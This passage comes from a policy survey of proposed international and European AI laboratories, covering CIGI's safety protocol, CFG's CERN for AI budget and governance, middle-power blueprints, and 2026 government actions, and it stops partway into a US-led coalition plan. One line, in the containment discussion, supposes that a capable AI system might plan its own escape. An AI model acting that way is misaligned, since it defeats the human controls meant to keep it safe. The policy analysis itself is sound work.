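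The paper compares the joint laboratory with an "AGI Manhattan Project" that one country would run for itself. One government could probably start sooner, since it would not have to negotiate over money or control. But its rivals would have a strong reason to start their own projects, and the race that tier three is supposed to prevent would continue between states.

Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy take Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, the high-containment facilities where scientists study pathogens such as Ebola, as a model for governance. These resemble a tier-three laboratory more closely than CERN does, because their main task is to keep something dangerous inside. Their practices could inform rules on who may enter, which experiments need approval and how staff report accidents.

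High-containment laboratories are a precedent for operating rules but not for joint ownership or a worldwide monopoly, because they are mostly national institutions and many countries have their own. Containment also differs, because a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike a virus, might plan its escape, and a thief could copy a model's weights without removing anything from the building.

The emergency measures fill a gap in the 2024 plan, which has no procedure for an accident at the laboratory. In the later paper, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy consider how the laboratory would identify and respond to global security threats from advanced AI development. A founding clause would need to specify who could order a shutdown and whether the laboratory had to warn states outside the protocol, since an escaped system could harm them too.

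### Joining the convention without the laboratory

The main advantage of a protocol is that governments can begin with what they already accept. States that wanted the laboratory could go ahead without waiting for the others. A state that opposed it could still join the convention, take part in its meetings and sign the safety protocol years later. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group adopt the safety protocol first, although they want it to apply universally eventually.

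Even a convention that doesn't create a laboratory takes time to negotiate. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) recounts that the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, began work on the first binding international treaty on AI in spring 2022 and negotiated for about two years. Each country has some choice over how that treaty applies to private companies. CIGI's safety protocol would have to bind those companies and set up five institutions, so it would probably take longer.

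Opponents inside the convention might also slow the protocol down. Parties to the UN climate convention never agreed on a voting rule and have made most decisions by consensus. If CIGI's Conference of the Parties worked the same way, a government that doesn't intend to join the laboratory could obstruct negotiations over it. The convention should therefore let willing states adopt a protocol without the others' consent.

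The greater danger is that the most important states never join the protocol. The United States ratified the climate convention in 1992 but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emissions targets. A similar refusal would do more damage here, because the safety protocol both limits development and establishes the laboratory. A country that joined only the convention could let its companies build tier-three systems while protocol members confined theirs to tier two, which would give those members good reason to leave.

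Cass-Beggs and colleagues would respond by denying computing power and other essential inputs to anyone outside the regulated system. MIRI similarly argues that its own agreement can succeed without worldwide membership if the coalition controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. This might work against a state that imports its chips, but it would be much harder against the United States, whose companies design most of the leading AI chips and run many of the largest data centres.

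The United States currently looks unlikely to join. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The same day, Canada and other governments asked UN members to consider an international body that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems crossed capability thresholds. Those functions resemble the work of CIGI's agency and council and do not require a laboratory. Canada is separately investing $150 million in Bengio's efforts to build safer AI, which it can do without a treaty.

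CIGI puts the laboratory and the limits in a single protocol, so a state can't accept one without the other. If they were in separate protocols, a state that accepted only the limits would give up tier-three systems without a share in the one institution allowed to build them, while a state that joined only the laboratory could learn from its research as its own companies kept competing. The drawback of a single protocol is that a dispute over the laboratory's site or budget could delay the licensing rules.

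The protocol could also take effect before the laboratory opened. Tier-three systems would be lawful only inside the laboratory, so until it opened they would be illegal everywhere. Members eager to use these systems would want to open the laboratory quickly, but members that preferred a ban could prolong it by delaying the budget. An opening date and an agreed first budget would make this harder.

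## The CERN-for-AI blueprint for Europe

A European laboratory would need fewer governments than CIGI's and could use existing laws. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has worked out much of the detail that CIGI left open in two reports. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, September 2024) estimates how much hardware and money the laboratory would need and proposes how it should protect its research. *Building CERN for AI* (early 2025) covers its organisation, members and legal form.

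CFG's laboratory would have no monopoly and would not depend on a compute cap, so it would have to compete with private developers.

### A mandate to build general-purpose AI

CFG proposes that the laboratory "pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and speed up socially useful applications. It gives priority to general-purpose systems, which can handle many kinds of task without special retraining, because they are overtaking specialised tools in tasks such as translation and finding software bugs, and because developers still cannot explain how these systems reach their answers. The mandate includes developing AI capabilities. CFG wants the laboratory to be able to work at the frontier eventually, though it would not have to do so from the start.

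Juijn and colleagues advise against copying the American companies, which have better infrastructure and years of confidential experience. They would fund three to ten programmes on approaches that companies neglect. One might combine neural networks with explicit logic. Others might try to prove mathematically that a system cannot leave set limits, build systems that imitate human reasoning to keep their behaviour predictable, or map the patterns inside existing models.

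MAGIC's monopoly would have shielded such designs from competition with stronger black-box models. CFG relies instead on customers preferring systems they can trust, and cites a Deloitte survey in which organisations that trusted AI were about a quarter more likely to adopt it. That figure does not show whether buyers would accept a weaker system because they trusted it more.

### Research divisions and teams

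The 2025 blueprint divides the research into four areas:

- Foundational programmes would study how models work and how to make them reliable.
- Scaling programmes would turn promising methods into large models and build datasets.
- Applied programmes would develop products for areas such as cybersecurity, laboratory robotics and power grids.
- Hardware programmes would work on efficient chips and on tamper-resistant features that help verify how people use them.

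At least a quarter of spending on computing and staff would go to foundational work, so that money does not shift towards quick results. If the rule covered the whole budget, it would reserve at least €7.5 billion for this work over three years. CFG sets no upper limit on the share that can go to scaling.

Most programmes would follow the ARPA model, with a Programme Director who has wide freedom to fund teams at universities and companies across Europe. In-house groups would do sensitive work and work that needs a permanent team. These groups would be modelled on focused research organisations, which concentrate full-time staff on one technical problem. CFG would accept a failure rate of about 90 per cent if the successes were important enough.

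### Who would run it

A board of political representatives, one from each member state, would control strategy. Unlike at CERN, votes could depend partly on how much each country had invested. A Commission representative might break ties. CFG prefers political representatives to scientists because AI is already political, and a board that only looked neutral would invite covert influence.

Two boards of independent experts would advise the politicians. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the laboratory kept to its purpose and publish part of its findings. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on enlarging programmes and releasing models, and would check safety procedures. Neither board could stop a project. The political board would decide on significant scaling, and its members would represent the governments that had paid for the laboratory and hoped to benefit from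 its products.

An Executive Director and directors of research, infrastructure, security and operations would manage daily work. The Executive Director could overrule and dismiss the other four. Juijn and colleagues also recommend hiring a famous chief scientist to attract other researchers, and a head of infrastructure from a large technology company, because few people in the public sector have built AI clusters on this scale.

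### Members and legal basis

The founders would be countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and take part only in less sensitive work. Full members might have to meet stricter standards on democracy, human rights and the rule of law. An existing member would guide each applicant through the process. The laboratory could suspend or expel a member for passing on technology without permission.

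At CFG's request, the Good Lobby, an advocacy organisation, compared six legal models and recommended a Joint Undertaking, a research body that the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A Joint Undertaking can take public and private money, sell products and set its own terms of employment. EU governments can found one by regulation, without ratifying a new treaty. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking for European supercomputers, was working ten months after the Commission proposed it.

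CFG rejected an intergovernmental organisation like CERN because negotiations would take too long. It rejected the model of the European Research Council, which funds individual scientists, because that structure has no legal personality and does not allow research with private partners. CFG also considered Imec, a Belgian research institute, and the European Research Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form for shared scientific facilities, but gives no separate reasons for not choosing them.

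The choice is awkward for the founders from outside the EU, whom CFG wants to be equal partners. The laboratory's board could give them equal votes, but only EU governments could amend the regulation that created the laboratory.

### The €31.5 billion budget

Juijn and colleagues estimated that the laboratory would need 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips, each containing two B200 processors, to compete with leading companies by 2026. They put the project's cost at €31.5 billion and proposed a budget of €30–35 billion over three years.

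| Item | Main assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Superchips | 200,000 at €65,000 each | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 470 megawatts at €14 million per megawatt | €6.5 billion |
| Connections between chips | 28 per cent and 15 per cent on top of the chip price | €5 billion |
| Staff | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, at 80 per cent use | €1.5 billion |
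| Other operations | Maintenance and administration | €1 billion |

Two of these figures do not quite follow from their assumptions, which give about €5.6 billion for the connections and about €0.9 billion for the energy. The differences cancel out, so the total is unchanged.

The chips would occupy one to five campuses. They exchange data constantly while training a model, so scattering them across every member state would slow them down considerably. If a B200 does about twice the work of an H100, the campuses together would match roughly 800,000 H100s, about half the capacity of the largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of. CFG puts the average life of an AI chip at four years, so the laboratory would soon need billions more in funding to replace them.

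The argument for spending so much is that a few developers will capture most of the market, so a cheaper laboratory would produce models nobody used. Juijn and colleagues support this with a graph of returns on investment, but its values are only illustrative. They add that Europe could rent the chips out if the research failed. The 2025 blueprint cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company with modest resources, as evidence that the richest developer does not always win. In a later response to the Commission, the Centre for Future Generations noted that even DeepSeek had needed infrastructure worth billions of dollars.

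CFG wants a Joint Undertaking partly because an average of €500,000 per employee is far above normal public salaries. The legal form alone would not guarantee such pay. EuroHPC, which is also a Joint Undertaking, chose to apply restrictive hiring conditions and nationality requirements, and had only 36 staff at the end of 2023.

Neither report specifies how much each government would pay. Juijn and colleagues consider joint EU borrowing, as during the COVID-19 pandemic, or pooling money from the Commission, member states and companies.

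### Security and the role of companies

The laboratory would have two security tiers, graded on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 5 might stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable attackers. Most research would be fairly open, at levels 1 and 2. Advanced models and sensitive defensive work would need levels 3 and 4.

Juijn and colleagues expect attacks with budgets of up to about $10 million, but they would initially protect model weights only to level 3, which is suited to defending against attacks costing about $1 million. They would apply level 4 to staff, with integrity tests and a programme to detect insider threats, and might add level 5 later.

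Companies would have no vote, but they could fund programmes in return for part of the intellectual property, rent spare computing time, and sell products based on the laboratory's models. The laboratory would publish its models at first. Once models became too dangerous to publish, it would license the weights to approved firms and run the most dangerous models itself.

In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki suggest paying members dividends from commercial models. That could conflict with the publication policy, because a model that anyone can download would probably earn less than one the laboratory kept private.

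### From proposal to first results

Neither report has a dated calendar. Together with advice that the Centre for Future Generations later gave the Commission, they imply this order:

1. The Commission draws up an action plan and formally proposes the Joint Undertaking.
2. EU governments adopt the founding regulation. At EuroHPC's pace, the body starts work ten months after the proposal.
3. The political board appoints the Executive Director and the first members of the expert boards. The Executive Director then chooses the other directors.
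4. Researchers start on rented cloud services and existing public supercomputers while builders prepare the large sites.
5. The laboratory invites proposals, and each candidate for Programme Director spends three months refining and defending a plan.
6. The directors approve the successful plans and assign each a security tier and a type of team.
7. Programmes run for five to seven years, after which the laboratory publishes or licenses the results.

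On these figures, the first programmes could begin a little over a year after the proposal, if recruitment caused no delay. They would finish years after the initial budget ran out. CFG therefore asks for long-term commitments and points to CERN's seven-year minimum membership.

### What is fixed and what is left to negotiate

| Question | Fixed in the reports | Left to negotiation |
|---|---|---|
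| Mandate | Four research areas and a minimum share for foundational work | A test for "trustworthy" |
| Membership | The proposed founders and two tiers | Voting weights, majorities and exact entry standards |
| Staffing | About 3,000 people and five directors | Pay scales and vetting rules |
| Compute | 200,000 superchips on one to five campuses | The location of the campuses and the main research centre |
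| Timetable | The length of each programme stage | An opening date and funding after the third year |
| Companies | Partners, licensees and advisers | Their shares of funding, patents and income |

MAGIC and CIGI's plan give no comparable figures for hardware, staff or cost. CFG was able to be more exact partly because its laboratory would place no obligations on outsiders. Its plan therefore doesn't have to define which systems are too dangerous for companies to build, or how to punish a country that builds them. Serious disputes could still arise, as the bargaining over ITER's site and staff posts showed.

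### What the EU has done

In her political guidelines of July 2024, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". The Commission is pursuing this mainly through RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which it launched as a pilot in Copenhagen in November 2025. RAISE is a "virtual institute" that coordinates researchers, data and computing across Europe without a central laboratory.

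The pilot has €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, according to InfoCom's *Νέα ευρωπαϊκή πρωτοβουλία για την επιτάχυνση των επιστημονικών ανακαλύψεων μέσω ΤΝ* (2025). That is about a three-hundredth of the budget CFG proposes. Of the €107 million, €75 million is for research networks and doctoral training. Horizon Europe is also to contribute €600 million for computing time at the planned AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres. The Commission aims to double Horizon Europe's yearly spending on AI to more than €3 billion, but that money covers far more than RAISE.

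RAISE was still in its pilot phase in June 2026, when the Commission was seeking scientists for the RAISE advisory board (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board*, 2026). In October the Commission began collecting pledges of models, computing time, data and money. Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind were among the first contributors (The Brussels Times, *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*). RAISE's further development depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034.

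Through a separate competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, in June 2026 to build an open model covering all 24 official EU languages. Pala (2026), in *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*, reports that the competition called for more than 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Parameter count measures size, so EUROPA's model could meet this target without matching the best models.

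As its prize, EUROPA may use up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year, according to aicentral's newsletter *Sovereign Compute*. aicentral also warns that Europe has no substitute if this one consortium fails. Juijn and colleagues counted about 32,000 AI chips in the whole EuroHPC network in 2024. Even if the network had grown tenfold since then, EUROPA's share would equal about 8,000 chips, compared with 400,000 processors in CFG's plan.

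The gigafactories come closest to CFG's plan in cost. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* describes a call for up to seven projects with up to €10 billion of EU and national money. CFG would spend about €25 billion on data centres. Applications were due by 12 November 2026. The Commission expects to choose the winners by early 2027, with construction to start later that year and operations within 18 months. The gigafactories will serve companies, universities and public authorities, and have no common research programme.

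The European Future AI Initiative of December 2026 looks more like a laboratory, because it will hire its own researchers and choose its own projects. Libnanews reports that the French presidency values the first phase at more than €1 billion, not all of it in cash. The founding partners include AMD, the American chip company, and Schwarz Digits, part of a German retail group. The states would form a European digital infrastructure consortium, a legal form not among the six that CFG compared.

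### The dispute over the CERN name

In October 2025 EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025), a notice on a Commission-run website, described RAISE as a planned "CERN for AI". Hoos and Irgens, who sit on the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, accuse the Commission of "playing with words". They argue that CERN succeeded because it has:

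- a founding treaty
- independence from companies and individual governments, with only public funding
- both a scientific and a political delegate from each member
- large and stable funding
- a physical centre
- a system of visiting researchers who take knowledge home.

RAISE has no treaty or physical centre, and it invites contributions from companies. Its training networks could spread knowledge between countries, but they would not bring scientists together at a shared machine.

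CFG's plan would fail some of the same tests. It has no treaty, accepts private money and puts only political representatives on its main board. Hoos and Irgens want a coalition of willing states to found a laboratory on CERN's terms. CFG would work through the EU and sees RAISE as a possible host for its research centre if RAISE becomes independent of the Commission. CERN's legal model offers more security, but a laboratory under CFG's plan could probably open sooner.

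The Commission bases its case for a distributed institute on Europe's existing laboratories. Its call for the part of RAISE that studies AI itself, in CORDIS's *Apply AI*, seeks leading institutes with their own facilities and research teams. Another call, the European Commission's *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science*, would link materials science laboratories to pool talent and spread expertise. The European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* explains that building RAISE in phases allows it to adapt as the technology and researchers' needs change.

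This approach suits materials science, where the data and experimental skills are already spread across many places. It also avoids a contest over the site and lets smaller countries take part, an advantage CFG recognises in its own distributed programmes. It is much less suited to training a frontier model, which needs many chips close together and a team that stays with the project.

The EU is paying for research networks, large data centres and a frontier model, but they have separate managers. CFG suggests RAISE could become the main user of the public share of the gigafactories. The €600 million set aside for computing time would cover one training run the size of Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates cost $490 million, with some left for experiments.

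## Laboratories built by middle powers

CFG's laboratory would rest on EU law, while two other plans from 2025 start from a wider group of countries. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in November, proposes a research partnership of bridge powers, which most other writers call middle powers. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public-private company formed by these countries' AI firms and national laboratories. Neither plan proposes a monopoly like MAGIC's or a halt to frontier AI development in the rest of the world.

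### Dependency or weakness

Charles Martinet, the lead drafter, wrote the Oxford blueprint with 28 co-authors, including Bengio and Hoos. They argue that a partnership of bridge powers can produce frontier models, and that these countries need such a partnership to protect their sovereignty, democratic values, economies and security.

The second part rests on a dilemma. If a government relies on American or Chinese AI, the supplier could copy sensitive data, restrict the service, demand worse terms of trade and decide which values the models reflect. Martinet and colleagues call this "dependency". If the government limits its use of foreign AI, it risks weakness, because the leading states may pull ahead in productivity, science and military operations.

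Seven months later, in June 2026, President Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, citing national security, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that the order had domestic cybersecurity motives and that nobody had seriously considered the harm to allies, which was a side effect. G7 leaders then discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give approved countries or companies access. The order supports the blueprint's warning about dependency, but the scheme suggests that allies might regain access by negotiation, at far lower cost than building a laboratory.

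In their blueprint, Martinet and colleagues compare four ways to obtain frontier AI: importing closed models, adopting open ones, backing national companies, and forming a partnership. They adapted the comparison from *Airbus for AI*, which also covered research consortia, including "CERN for AI proposals", and rated them uncompetitive because they have the wrong incentives for making products and limited access to capital. Martinet and colleagues omit consortia and give the partnership they propose the best rating for competitiveness, sovereignty and cost.

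### Whether the pooled resources are enough

According to the blueprint, in October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to 1,079,000 H100 chips, China 231,000 and the other six G7 countries 79,000 combined. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours, so the six countries' chips could have trained it in a little over four months if their owners had stopped all other work and linked the machines efficiently. The first part of the thesis is therefore plausible for a single model at the 2025 frontier. Staying at the frontier is harder, because a developer also needs chips for experiments, failed runs and the next model.

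Martinet and colleagues expected five EU gigafactories to add more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. On the Commission's current timetable, most of this capacity will arrive later, and the partnership would have to share it with other users.

The chips would be in several countries. The blueprint treats concentrating them as a marginal advantage, whereas CFG thought that scattering them would slow training considerably. As evidence that countries can pool sites, Martinet and colleagues cite a federated learning project by the University of Bristol and GENCI, France's supercomputing agency. In federated learning, each centre keeps its data and helps train a shared model. The project is still researching the method and has not used it to train a frontier model.

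The blueprint projects these costs for the leading developers:

| Year | One leading training run | One leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

Martinet and colleagues based their projection on past growth rates, and warn that this method has significant limitations. They note much higher forecasts, including one from Anthropic's chief executive of $5–10 billion for a training run in 2026. Even on their lower projection, the EU's commitments of more than €20 billion would pay for roughly one leading cluster in 2028. They do not give a total budget for the partnership.

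Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, estimates the total cost at about $500 billion over four years, more than ten times CFG's budget. The largest item is $275–300 billion for about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips and the data centres to hold them. He also includes $65 billion for staff and $80 billion for measures, such as electricity subsidies, to stop voters turning against the project. He says his numbers may be well off but thinks they are the right order of magnitude. According to a summary of an interview with him, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he expects every six months of delay to add about $100 billion.

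The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The blueprint cites DeepSeek and Mistral as developers that came close to the frontier with less money. Leicht replies that the low figures published for Chinese models cover only the final training run, leaving out earlier experiments and the computing that a laboratory's own coding agents use. His objection is good and also applies to the blueprint's projected costs per run.

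Martinet and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers on Google Scholar either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one. This count includes a Canadian who has spent twenty years at a company in California, so the partnership would have to persuade some of the 87 to come home. Citation counts also reflect influential papers, which may be old, more than recent experience of training large models. Leicht thinks such experience is essential because former employees of the leading laboratories bring unpublished techniques. He would pay about 3,000 technical staff $40 billion over four years, or more than $3 million each a year, whereas CFG assumed an average of €500,000.

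The blueprint gives no figures to support its case on data. It argues that most training data is already public and that the expensive part is paying experts to label it, a cost members could share. Members could also contribute government and industrial datasets that American companies do not have.

Nearly all of this depends on chips from American companies, as Martinet and colleagues acknowledge in their notes. Members would rely less on American models but still need American hardware. That is some improvement, because a chip keeps working after delivery, while a supplier can withdraw an online model in a day. But the laboratory would need new chips every few years. Leicht suggests that members threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials if Washington blocks chip sales, though he calls this a highly risky bet.

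### If the partnership falls short

Martinet and colleagues say the investment is "not all-or-nothing", because a partnership that failed to reach the frontier would still have attracted researchers, built datasets and infrastructure, and helped governments use AI well.

Leicht disagrees. He argues that if the United States tightly restricts its best models, a laboratory some months behind can't observe them closely enough to copy them, and its second-best system won't protect anyone. If access stays open, he argues, importing is cheaper. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay on whether middle powers should build their own foundation models, recommends buying American frontier AI while keeping sovereign models as a fallback.

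The fallback argument partly answers Leicht's objection. A government has to decide whether to build a laboratory years before it knows whether access will last, and a weaker model is better than none if a hospital system or tax office suddenly loses its supplier. But the argument would not justify spending $500 billion, and a weaker model would not help much against a rival with far stronger military AI.

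### The terms of the partnership

The blueprint leaves the founding members to decide most of what a founding clause would contain. It does not name those members or specify a voting rule, site, opening date or phases. Martinet and colleagues urge rapid action because the cost of entry is rising, but they come closest to describing a sequence when they advise that the partnership could begin with rented computers and should then move to hardware that members own and host.

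They are more definite about structure, proposing a few core facilities, fewer than there are member states, so that enough researchers work together. Countries could join as founders or as less involved research partners. They would contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and their licensing rights could be equal or proportional to their contributions. Appointed leaders would run the work under government supervision, without seeking consensus on every decision. The founders would choose whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them.

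The agreement would also have to cover trade secrets. ITER's rules deal at length with patents and licences, but frontier developers rarely patent their methods, because a patent discloses them. Members would need rules on what a researcher may take home, and the blueprint contains none.

The partnership would fund many small exploratory projects alongside a few large training runs. It would concentrate on reasoning, planning and trustworthiness, and national companies would adapt the shared models for particular uses. *Capability club*, a February 2026 proposal from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, also favours joint research on alternative approaches, such as AI for robots. Leicht considers such approaches unlikely to succeed. If a better method exists, he expects a company with more chips to find it first, so he would copy the methods and organisation of today's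 leading laboratories.

Leicht also considers the risk that members might leave, which the blueprint barely addresses. The United States could offer a member data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for withdrawing. He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, because he doubts that Britain, Japan and South Korea would reliably join. Members would commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, in a form they could not take back if they left.

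### The Airbus model

In the late 1960s, Europe's aircraft makers were each too small to compete with Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. France and Germany, and later Britain and Spain, combined their efforts in Airbus. Airbus began as an economic interest grouping, a form under French law in which the partner companies kept their own factories and sold aircraft jointly. It became a single company only in 2001. France took on avionics and final assembly, Germany the fuselage, Britain the wings and Spain the tail. Governments provided funding and promised in advance to support demand.

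Tan and colleagues borrow this split between national producers and a common product. Each country would nominate a "national entity", which might be a private company such as France's Mistral or Canada's Cohere, or a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN. These entities would together form a Public AI Company to handle pre-training (the first and most expensive stage of building a model), share computing power, and sell under one brand through one interface. Each entity would then adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres. Some countries might operate a model under their own name without having built it, as airlines do with aircraft.

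The proposal differs from its precedent in a few ways. The division of labour could change as members' abilities changed, and there would be no permanent national quotas, because these might put politics ahead of customers. The company would have milestones and a plan for closing if it missed them. Its legal form is undecided. Tan and colleagues mention a merger, a cooperative like the early Visa, a loose federation, or something designed for the purpose.

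They acknowledge that aerospace differed from AI. Airbus sold to a small number of airlines and armed forces, many of them close to governments, so states could help to guarantee demand. AI services have hundreds of millions of users who can switch easily. In mid-2025 ChatGPT had about 80 per cent of the world's consumer chatbot market, while Mistral's Le Chat had less than 4 per cent even in France. Aircraft also stay on the market for decades, whereas AI companies release new models every few months.

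The company would begin with two to four laboratories. Tan and colleagues estimate that ten people working from existing open models could build a first product in three months, using 100,000 hours of chip time at a cost of about $150,000. Epoch AI's estimate of the chip time for Grok 4 is about 2,500 times larger. A pilot this small could show whether the laboratories work well together and whether anyone wants the product, but not whether the laboratories can reach the frontier.

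| Question | Oxford blueprint | Airbus for AI | Leicht's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Frontier models, with an emphasis on reliability | Frontier models and a commercial service | A model equal to the best American ones |
| Membership | Unnamed bridge powers | Ten named countries and others, starting with two to four laboratories | The EU, Canada and Australia first |
| Staffing | Leading researchers at a few core sites | Staff of existing national entities | About 3,150 people, many from American laboratories |
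| Compute | Existing and planned public facilities, plus new investment | Public computing from each sponsor | About 3 million Blackwell-class chips |
| Timetable | None | A three-month pilot | A frontier model perhaps two years after launch |
| Companies | May share data and build applications | May serve as national entities | Selected firms bought and absorbed |

### Another competitor at the frontier

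A middle-power laboratory would add to the number of frontier developers, whereas MAGIC and CIGI's safety protocol would ease the race by reducing it. The laboratory would also create another set of model weights for spies to steal, and its progress might lead American and Chinese developers to hurry. The blueprint's promise to strengthen members' military capabilities makes this reaction more likely. Bengio's 2023 plan, by contrast, would have forbidden members to use the results for military dominance.

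Martinet and colleagues reply that their partnership would not have to pursue short-term profit or market share, so it could put more effort into safe and trustworthy systems. They argue that it would also attract researchers who dislike the secrecy of private laboratories, and that companies might improve their own conduct to keep these researchers. It would also give its members more influence over international rules. In *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, they add that cooperation "need not be antagonistic toward dominant powers" and give the example of the Trillion Parameter Consortium, in which laboratories from several countries, including the United States, work together on large models for science.

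A laboratory without shareholders has one less source of pressure to race, but governments can still race for security or prestige. A consortium for scientific models is also less threatening to Washington than a laboratory that hopes to "track or even surpass" the frontier. The argument about influence seems stronger, because states with no frontier developer have little to offer in a negotiation over slowing down AI development.

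Supporters of the Airbus plan cannot make the profit argument, because Tan and colleagues want the company's long-term success to depend on competing with ChatGPT, Claude and other leading models. Taylor and Tan reply instead, in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, that the laboratory would give away its base models as public infrastructure. In the Gulf Times version of the article, they add that it would not be "another monolithic AI titan". Free models would spread economic power more widely, but they could make the safety problem worse, since nobody can recall a dangerous model after publication.

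The objection matters more if the laboratory succeeds. A newcomer a year behind would hardly alarm the several companies already competing at the frontier, but one that caught up might. The founders could reduce the danger by promising to pause whenever the leading developers accepted a verified pause. Neither plan includes such a promise or sets a level of risk at which the laboratory would stop its own work.

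Some advisers think middle powers should use their influence without building a laboratory. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a June 2026 meeting in Ottawa where participants wanted these countries to form an authority over AI companies, separate from Washington and Beijing. One policy adviser there said that a Canadian call for a pause would achieve nothing at present because Canada lacked the bargaining chips. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises against frontier development because catching up looks very hard, and recommends securing access to other countries' models. Chatham House similarly prefers investment in skills and research, combined with strategic partnerships.

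### What governments did in 2026

No government is publicly known to have adopted either plan. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) described its team as "actively incubating the idea" with partners but named no state that had agreed to take part.

Canada and Germany have come closest to the blueprint's starting point. In December 2025 their ministers listed possible subjects for a joint declaration on AI, including computing infrastructure, talent and frontier AI (Government of Canada, *Joint statement by Canada’s Minister Solomon and Germany’s Minister Wildberger*, 2025). They signed the declaration in Munich on 14 February 2026 and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). ICT Business' *Canada and Germany Step Up AI Cooperation* describes the agreed work as expanding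 secure computing, supporting research and commercial use, and training people. The agreement is a declaration of intent, and neither government has announced a joint laboratory under it.

A commercial deal looks more like Airbus, in that two national champions are combining across a border with public money. Cohere, Canada's best-known AI developer, is effectively acquiring Germany's Aleph Alpha. *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) treats the deal as part of a wider search for alternatives to American and Chinese technology. Canada is investing $1.6 billion in Cohere, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. But one company is taking over the other, and there is no consortium of states to direct the combined company.

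In October Canada also joined EuroHPC, the European supercomputer network. BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* quotes Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, calling this "access to a compute power no one can build alone". Canadian researchers and companies may apply to use JUPITER, a German supercomputer. The blueprint counts JUPITER's 24,000 graphics processors towards its pool, but Canadians will compete with other applicants for time on the machine, and no one has reserved a share for training a common model.

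Most other cooperation concerns testing. Britain said in April that it would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other ‘middle powers’ on AI security, minister says* (2026). In July the Canadian and South Korean safety institutes agreed to exchange methods for evaluating models, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). These agreements could help a future laboratory check its models, but they don't commit anyone to building one.

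Several likely members have joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for minerals, chips and AI models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* lists Japan, South Korea and the EU among its 24 signatories and notes that middle powers have built no equivalent. The European Future AI Initiative is a start, but the public computing time under discussion for it equals about 11,400 chips, compared with the 3 million in Leicht's estimate.

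## Laboratories led by great powers

The United States already has the chips, companies and researchers that middle powers would struggle to assemble, and China has more of them than any other country except the United States. Two proposals would build the laboratory around these powers. In one, the United States would lead a coalition of allies and hold most of the votes. In the other, the United States and China would merge two of their best laboratories and share the results.

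*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the coalition. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation. He made the plan very concrete so that others could criticise it, and he expects many of the details to be wrong. The plan is the central proposal in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). Forethought regards most of the series as work in progress and does not currently plan to pursue the subject.

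### Members, shares and votes

MacAskill's project would build AGI and eventually superintelligence. He defines AGI as a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when a system had met this definition.

The project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan is at least as important to that industry, but MacAskill leaves it out to improve the chances that China will join. China would not be a founder either, because he presumes the United States would refuse. Taiwan and China could become non-founding members, as could the European Union and large companies.

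Members would buy equity in the project, and their votes would depend on it.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
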